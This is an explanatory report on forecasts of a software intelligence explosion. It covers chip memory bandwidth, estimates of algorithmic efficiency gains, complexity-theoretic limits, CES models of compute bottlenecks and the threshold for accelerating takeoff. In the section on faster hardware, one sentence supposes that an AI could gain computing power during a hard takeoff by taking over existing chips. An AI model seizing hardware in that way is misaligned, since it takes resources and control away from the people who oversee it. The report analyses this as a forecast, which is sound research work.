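For many years, chips' arithmetic speed grew much faster than their memory bandwidth. An analysis reposted by the electronics site ALLPCB found that arithmetic speed doubled about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 20-fold in ten years and memory bandwidth about 5-fold. One reason for this "memory wall", according to Cannell, is that halving the size of a chip's features lets engineers fit four times as many transistors into the same area, but at most twice as many wires to outside memory.

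The gap is still growing from one NVIDIA chip to the next. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported that Rubin has 3.5 times its predecessor's speed for training arithmetic, 2.8 times its memory bandwidth and 2 times the speed of its links between chips. NVIDIA has lowered the listed memory bandwidth since the launch, to about 2.4 times the predecessor's.

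The world's total memory bandwidth has been catching up with its total computing power, however. Epoch AI estimates that bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold per year and computing power 3.4-fold. These totals depend on how many chips companies buy and which kinds, as well as on how much each chip improves. Epoch AI expects the slower of the two to limit growth in the long run, so it models the capacity to run a fixed model as growing 3.4-fold per year. The supply of high-bandwidth memory also limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye based their forecast of the number of agents on shipments of this memory.

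Counting FLOP can therefore be a poor measure of how much work AI hardware can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* combined this index with chip sales and estimated that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6 times. This gain in throughput means that the world can run more agents, though each agent may not think any faster.

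The gains can look even larger in tests that require a minimum speed. NVIDIA found that a Rubin rack produced up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as a GB300 rack when each user had to get 160 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic and memory have improved far less than that. A likely explanation is that the older rack can reach that speed only by serving very few users at a time, which makes its total output small.

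### Getting around the limit

Some designs reduce how much data a model must read. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the weight data to be read, though too little precision can make a model worse. Kimi K2.6 compresses its stored context, which roughly triples the arithmetic needed to refer back to earlier tokens. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

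Speculative decoding produces more tokens each time the weights are read. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass and keeps the ones that match its own output. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed when memory is the limit, and raises a system's total output 1.6 to 2 times when the time spent on prompts is counted. It helps a single user as well as a whole batch, so it is one of the few methods that raise serial speed on existing hardware.

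Other chips put the memory on the processor itself. According to Hashrate Index, a trade site, the Groq 3 chip has about 500 megabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of about 80 terabytes per second. A 100-gigabyte model would need 200 of these chips. If the chips read their shares one after another, each token would take 1.25 milliseconds. That is 800 tokens per second before any delays between chips, compared with 192 for a single Rubin. Because the higher speed requires 200 chips, an AI company might reserve such hardware for problems where one long chain of reasoning holds up everything else.

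Better software can raise both throughput and serial speed without new chips. In doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), a code-optimising system called Maxwell rewrote the software that runs the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on NVIDIA's B200 chips. Maxwell's version had three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used program for the same job. With more than a hundred sessions running at once, it was also twice as fast as vLLM for each user.

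## How much algorithmic efficiency can still rise

Software can reduce the computing power needed to train or run a model. If a new method reaches the same test score with a third of the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Forecasters often multiply efficiency by computing power and call the result "effective compute". In a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays roughly fixed, so nearly all growth in effective compute has to come from efficiency.

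### Estimates from past models

Outsiders can't retrain the leading models with older methods, so they estimate efficiency gains from released models. For each model they need a release date, an estimate of the training compute and a measure of ability. The simplest approach is to pick a level of ability and see how much less compute later models needed to reach it. If one model reached that level with 10^25 FLOP and another did so a year later with 10^24, efficiency rose tenfold in that year.

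Ability is hard to measure over long periods because each benchmark covers a narrow range. Old models score close to zero on hard tests, and new ones get nearly everything right on easy tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting one formula to 1,324 scores:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty scores 73%. With this scale, the main method gave an estimated efficiency gain of 6× per year, and two other analyses of the data gave 10× and 20×.

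*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead uses the cost of running models, and finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 5- to 10-fold per year. Limiting the data to open models, to control for competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices leaves a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 3× per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this figure as 3.22× and notes that it is close to an older estimate for pretraining.

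The highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which counts only models that reached some level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model. The estimate is for catch-up progress, and following others to a known level may be much easier than getting there first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower estimate of 2× to 6× per year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviewed the evidence and guessed 10× per year, including gains from post-training.

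| Source | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A 2024 study | – | 2–6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute, combined benchmarks | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement of the evidence | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 60× | – |

The ranges are wide because there is little data, and the evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year." GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Most of the statistical models also assume that every company has equally good software at any given time, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model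 Development?* (2026) reports that developers can differ up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same ability. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this kind of error could make true progress as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's earlier estimates.

### The share that comes from data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency rose 10× per year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two networks have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests that much of the efficiency gain comes from better training text. Beren Millidge had made the same case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

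*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this using one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. Small models were trained with different combinations of recipe and text. To reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, training with the 2025 recipe took 3.7 times less compute than with the 2019 recipe, and training on the 2025 text took 12.0 times less than on the 2019 text. Changing both reduced the compute needed by 1.57× per year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

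The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were filtering crawls of the whole web, sometimes with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

The largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, so the test probably overstates the benefit of better data. Poor text does more harm to a small model, which has little capacity, than to a large one, which can tolerate a lot of it. Patel and Han also think newer recipes are valuable mainly because they let much larger training runs work without breaking down, which the test doesn't measure.

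Better data don't require more chips, so this kind of progress could continue in a software intelligence explosion. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that much of the work consists of training on different selections of text and seeing what works, which automated researchers could do. But the collections in the experiment were mostly selected from the same web crawl, and the gains from choosing better text from a fixed supply are limited. Synthetic text might add to that supply, though the experiment didn't test it.

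Distillation can also inflate the estimates. The small model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They took a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements increased efficiency by less than 2×. All of them together, including the change from the LSTM (the kind of network that transformers replaced), increased it by 7.9×. Even with generous allowances for better data and other factors they couldn't test, the total was under 100×.

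They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. To reach an easy target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times less. Its advantage grows with scale, and extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 makes it far larger:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× |
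| Everything else tested or estimated | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two gains depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At small scale, the gain over the period may have been only about 20×, less than the 32× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of better hardware.

Measured efficiency can keep rising for years without any new inventions, as long as training runs keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all of the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency rises by about 63% per year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers.

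Gains of this sort stop when the hardware stops growing. A new invention as good as the transformer would still help immediately on a fixed stock of chips, and it would help more on a larger stock. But such inventions are rare, and a small experiment may not reveal them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and confirm.

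I would be a mistake to lean too hard on the 352×.

The LSTM runs ended below 10^17 FLOP, so the figure extrapolates a trend by a factor of about 100,000. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

### A ceiling of about 13 orders of magnitude

In February 2025, Forethought published a rough estimate of how far software could improve before it reached effective physical limits. It assumed that the human brain uses about 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning. Extending the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, it supposed that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train. If each operation GPT-6 performed once trained were about as useful as one of the brain's, human learning would be 100,000 times as efficient as GPT-6's training, so training efficiency could rise by at least that factor.

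The brain's efficiency is probably not the limit either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of the material they learn from is poor. The brain evolved through blind search and had to be built from living cells, and people have to coordinate through language. Forethought estimates that overcoming these limitations leaves room for another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude in efficiency gains, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

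Both steps of this estimate are shaky. A model's version number is a poor guide to its training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. If the first model to match a person's use of each operation took 10^27 FLOP, the first gap would shrink from five orders of magnitude to three. The second step is a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be, which nobody can measure yet. Even so, nine orders of magnitude would take 9 years to gain at 10× per year, or 19 years at 3×, so this ceiling is too far away to slow progress soon unless progress becomes much faster.

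### Problems that stay hard

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, bases a different limit on how hard the problems themselves are. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

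In the NP problem 3-SAT, the solver gets a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and has to decide whether any setting of the *n* variables satisfies them all. Checking one setting is easy, but there are 2^*n* settings. A solver that tries them all can handle only ten more variables with a thousand times more computing power. A polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Most experts think no such algorithm exists, which would mean that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

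In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy expects that if they do differ, better solutions to some problems will "come from additional hardware resources not higher intelligence". A LessWrong post about Loosemore and Goertzel's essay applied a similar argument to chips. Laying out circuits involves the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through many points), and managing memory involves colouring graphs. Both problems are hard in the same sense as 3-SAT, so each generation of chips might help less in designing the next.

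Yampolskiy calls an improvement "trivial" if it leaves the problem in the same complexity class, and "fundamental" if it moves the problem to an easier one. By this standard, a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency is trivial. The label makes sense in complexity theory, but a gain of that size is enough to transform what an AI company can do.

He also offers a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, but rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting was then part of a solution, so the original program could solve the problem. This shows only that the original program could solve it in principle. AlphaZero's code could play superhuman chess in the same sense before training began, but training still greatly improved how well it played in the time available.

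### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. If *c* were 0.1, this minimum would double with every ten extra variables. ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which could be true even if 3-SAT were only slightly harder than polynomial.

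In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) with a faster algorithm. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced with ChatGPT's help and posted a month later.

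Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

The *O* leaves a constant unspecified. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent is about 0.97*n* for a million variables and falls to half of *n* only at about 10^77 variables. The exponent eventually drops below *cn* for any positive *c*, however small, which refutes the hypothesis. But the running time is still far from polynomial, and P versus NP remains open.

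These algorithms, as they stand, won't solve any practical problem faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) lowers one threshold for Anthropic's method from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

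The theoretical consequences are also limited. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that some related problems, including Vertex Cover, gain subexponential algorithms. The new algorithms don't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Hundreds of proofs that other problems are hard assumed ETH, but Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many still hold almost unchanged under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis rules out algorithms that solve 3-SAT in about 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99, and the new algorithms don't contradict it.

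Yampolskiy's argument depends only on P and NP being different, so the refutation doesn't affect it either. The refutation does weaken confidence in conjectured limits generally. Mistaken claims about such limits have a long history. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) reports that the researcher Yablonski once wrongly claimed to have proved that brute-force search was unavoidable. Researchers have since found better methods for many of the classic problems.

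### Good answers instead of perfect ones

A stronger reply to Yampolskiy is that useful self-improvement rarely requires exact solutions to worst-case problems. Finding the weights that best fit a set of data is NP-hard even for some tiny neural networks, but developers still train networks with trillions of weights because they only need good weights. Similarly, a delivery company still saves money with a route one per cent longer than the shortest. Engineers routinely use 3-SAT solvers to check chip designs, since practical cases are often much easier than the worst cases.

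Approximation has limits too. *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release of 6 October included a proof of the unique games conjecture. The conjecture is known to imply that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for dividing a network into two groups can guarantee more than about 88% of the maximum possible number of links between them. This limit also applies to the worst case, and an algorithm may do much better on the networks people need to divide.

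None of this guarantees that good improvements are easy to find. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that they might be so sparse among all possible programs that no search could find them reliably enough to sustain self-improvement. Complexity theory doesn't settle whether they are that sparse. People have kept finding some over the past decade, though perhaps only one as valuable as the transformer.

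### Faster hardware as a way out

Loosemore and Goertzel argued that if better software proved too complex to write, an AI could turn to faster hardware instead. The LessWrong post called this insufficient because designing hardware is also hard.

Forethought estimates that current chip technology could still become about 200 times as energy-efficient. Landauer's limit, the physical minimum on the energy needed to erase a bit, allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per operation, that is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about three million times the efficiency of chips in early 2025.

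But getting there takes time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5× per year. At that rate it doubles about every 20 months, and a thousandfold gain takes 17 years. Making more chips of the current kind is quicker at first. Redwood Research guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that AI chips used about 15% of the world's chip-making capacity, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before manufacturers need new factories. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there only at the end of 2024.

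A hard takeoff lasts days to months, so an AI that had run out of software improvements could get more computing power during one mainly by taking over existing chips. An AI might design chips much faster than people do, and robots might shorten construction, but a new factory would have to be built many times faster than any so far to contribute in time.

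## Whether research stalls without more computing power

An AI company can copy an automated researcher as easily as any other file. The copies need chips to run on, but better software lets the same chips run more copies and makes each one more capable, so the supply of research labour could grow quickly without more chips. Experiments are harder to multiply, because if testing a new training method takes a thousand chips for a week, adding researchers doesn't shorten the test.

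Sceptics therefore expect a software intelligence explosion to stall. A company with far more researchers could use its chips more carefully, but only until it had removed the waste. After that, each improvement would take more experiments to find than the last, so with a fixed number of chips progress would slow.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

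*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the computing power available for research and *L* is research labour, with today's level of each set to 1. The weight α measures how much today's progress depends on computing power, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other.

Suppose *K* stays at 1, α is 0.5 and labour, *L*, grows without limit. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). For ρ = −1 the limit is 2, so unlimited labour would only double the pace of research. For ρ = −0.2 the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes √(*KL*), which grows without limit as *L* does.

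| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

Most of the dispute is about ρ, because small differences in it change the ceiling enormously. The ceiling also depends on the weight α. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending at a leading laboratory. If α is two thirds, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6.

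Research can continue even if its speed has a ceiling. At 32 times today's pace, one month would bring as much progress as 32 months do now, at least until new ideas became much harder to find.

### Epoch AI's objection and Davidson's replies

Nobody had measured ρ for AI research when Epoch AI made its version of the objection, so Epoch AI used an estimate from manufacturing. A 2014 study of American factories had estimated an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.7 between labour and capital. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), this corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that with a value like this, a software explosion would end before improving efficiency even tenfold.

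Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that he wasn't sure how Epoch AI had arrived at its tenfold figure, but he agreed that ρ = −0.4 would limit research to about six times its present speed. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit it to between about 2 and 100 times its present speed.

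Davidson doubts that such numbers apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate them from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms can't make good use of extra workers until they have reorganised production. Reorganising may take a factory years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

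The factory data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or quicker. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. That improvement alone would produce about the largest speedup that ρ = −0.4 allows. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that headcount is a poor measure of research labour.

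Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. Unlimited superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and remove waste from every part of the software. He thinks they would speed up progress at least tenfold and probably more than thirtyfold. This estimate is an informed intuition, based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

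His most important reply is that experiments can come to need less computing power. Researchers need chips only to run experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments, which the objection treats as fixed, would therefore grow during an intelligence explosion.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative enough. Better algorithms don't make such experiments more plentiful, because the company uses the same algorithms to make its largest models more capable. Davidson responds that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the world's capacity for these experiments fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

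That is good evidence against a strict limit, but laboratories' staff also grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s, which could have made up for some of the missing experiments. The large past advances that took a lot of computing power to confirm also favour the sceptics, since even a thousand small experiments might not have revealed them.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone will multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. He also says the exact value within his range makes little difference early on, while labour is up to 1,000 times the human contribution. But the table gives a pace of 10 at one end of the range and 32 at the other, a considerable difference for governments trying to keep up.

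### Estimates from AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of AI companies themselves. They gathered figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more of whichever input has become cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

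ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

*H* is the number of staff, *w* is the average wage and *r* is the price of computing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and σ is 1, the company will use ten times as much computing per employee and split its budget between computing and staff as before. If σ is 0, the amount of computing per employee won't change.

The estimate was 2.58, which would mean a 380-fold increase in that example. At that value, computing power and labour are good substitutes, and the formula has no upper limit.

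Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, and estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

Both results come from the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much of it that wages became a smaller share of their research costs, as one would expect if computing can replace researchers. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as one would expect if nothing can replace experiments.

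The second estimate has a serious weakness, which is that it doesn't use any observed change in the number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much computing for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A larger fraction wouldn't matter if it were constant, but any constant fraction means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. Once the regression accounts for training compute, only the number of staff can vary, so the result depends on how hiring moved with prices and the size of training runs.

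The data on staff are also rough, because the headcounts include people who don't do research and some wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu tried several variations, and the second estimate stayed near or below zero. The first estimate usually stayed well above 1, but a different way of pricing computing lowered it to 0.89, with a margin of error that includes 1. A value of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which would limit how much faster research could become, but with α = 0.5 the limit would be more than 300 times.

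Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Another model from the autumn of 2026, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves out the computing power used for experiments.

Even without a ceiling, fixed hardware could prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill estimate the returns to research, which are above 1 if doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency. By their estimates, OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022 and its staff about 2.3-fold, while efficiency tripled. With computing power weighted at two thirds, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold, which gives returns of just under 1.

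If ρ is 0 and only labour can grow, labour's one-third weight reduces those returns to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill also estimated returns from counts of published papers. The central values are above 1, but the same adjustment brings them all below 1. With returns below 1, progress would speed up at first and later fizzle. Davidson, by contrast, thinks returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion if ρ is 0. The true returns may be higher than Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI estimate, because academic research, whose inputs probably grew more slowly, also contributed to the company's progress.

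Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they invent, and testing how often methods that work in small models also work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well, perhaps with AI agents because they cost less than people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. The managers would be guessing, but they know more about the trade-off than outsiders do.

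### Where laboratories use their computing power

Most research computing doesn't go into the final training of the models companies release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies, using the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
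|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released, so not all of it was experimentation. The shares are of spending, not FLOP. Chips often sit idle during research while someone fixes a failed job, so research probably accounts for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

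The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, similar to the other companies' shares.

A company that knows what has worked elsewhere should need fewer experiments. Identifying the best of four methods takes only two bits of information, but finding it by experiment may cost millions of dollars in chip time. A competitor that hears about the result can skip most of that computation. This might explain why MiniMax spent a larger share on final training runs, but Z.ai is also behind the leaders and its share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

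Laboratories could also move chips from other uses to research. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it had stopped serving users, it could have doubled its research computing once, but it would have lost most of its revenue. Automated researchers make dividing the chips harder, because they run on chips that experiments could use.

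### How much AI speeds up research now

The largest reported gains are in code. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. But much of this code may be for products rather than research, and researchers don't necessarily learn eight times as much from eight times as much code.

Estimates of productivity are lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by the evaluation organisation METR in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. People can misjudge how much AI helps them, and a 2025 trial found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive.

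Suppose AI multiplied research labour by four. With computing power fixed and α at 0.5, the CES formula gives a research speedup of 1.6 times if ρ is −1 and 2 times if ρ is 0. These speedups would be hard to tell apart even with a perfect measurement of current progress. The difference would become obvious only with far more automated labour than laboratories have now.

Some of the evidence concerns judgement, which matters more for this dispute because labour would make up for missing chips through better choices. When Anthropic compared its models' AI research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. This is a clear improvement, but choosing well at one point in a project is easier than deciding which project to start.

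OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) also reports that the share of the company's research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. OpenAI warns that figures like this do not measure research progress on their own. It also tests its models directly on tasks such as debugging research systems and improving another model, and the combined score rose from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure what a model can do on separate tasks, so they don't show how much sooner the next model will be ready.

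Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the speedup is large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. They estimate that research effort has had to triple each year to keep efficiency tripling. For the acceleration to sustain itself, seven more points of ability would therefore have to triple research effort, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

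Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when any benefit from AI was still doubtful. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the fourfold gain is right, each of those points added about 9%. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress had probably not reached the threshold, but they think the effect of each point is growing.

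The threshold and the gain per point are both uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency is rising tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed, and research effort is still only tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the fourfold gain, at 9% per point, would exceed it. If the gain was only twofold, each point added about 4%, which is below either threshold. Even the 9% may be too high, because it rests on the assumption that a speedup in people's own tasks speeds up all research equally, including the experiments they wait for.

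### How quickly the supply of chips is growing

The supply of computing power is growing. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the data did not yet include sales of NVIDIA's new Rubin chips.

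Individual laboratories have grown faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. A laboratory can't outgrow the industry indefinitely, because doing so requires taking an ever larger share of the chips.

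In the CES formula, doubling computing power doubles the ceiling on the pace of research. If a laboratory's chips doubled every nine months, a ceiling of 32 times today's pace would rise to 64 times after nine months and 128 times after eighteen. Over three months, the ceiling would rise by only about a quarter.

New chips help less if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The computing power used for training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than chip sales are growing now. If both trends continued, each year's new chips could run almost 50% fewer near-frontier experiments than the previous year's. Laboratories would then depend even more on learning from small experiments, the skill Davidson expects automated researchers to improve.

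## How the limits combine to set the speed of takeoff

In a software intelligence explosion, better software adds to the research effort, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down on fixed hardware depends on which effect is stronger. Forecasters measure this balance with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ho and Whitfill's returns to research are essentially the same quantity, which they estimate at about 0.3 for OpenAI if only labour can grow.

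### Why the threshold is 1

If *r* is 2, each doubling of total effort doubles efficiency twice. One doubling of efficiency then needs total effort to rise by a factor of only 2^(1/2), or about 1.4. In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But it also doubles the AI workforce, because the same chips can now run twice as many copies. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

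2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

This assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but in practice they duplicate some of each other's work and compete for chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) accounts for this with a second number, *p*. Doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of research by 2^*p*, a gain of 23% at the central estimate of *p* = 0.3. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)). The threshold for *r* is still 1, but progress speeds up or slows down more gradually.

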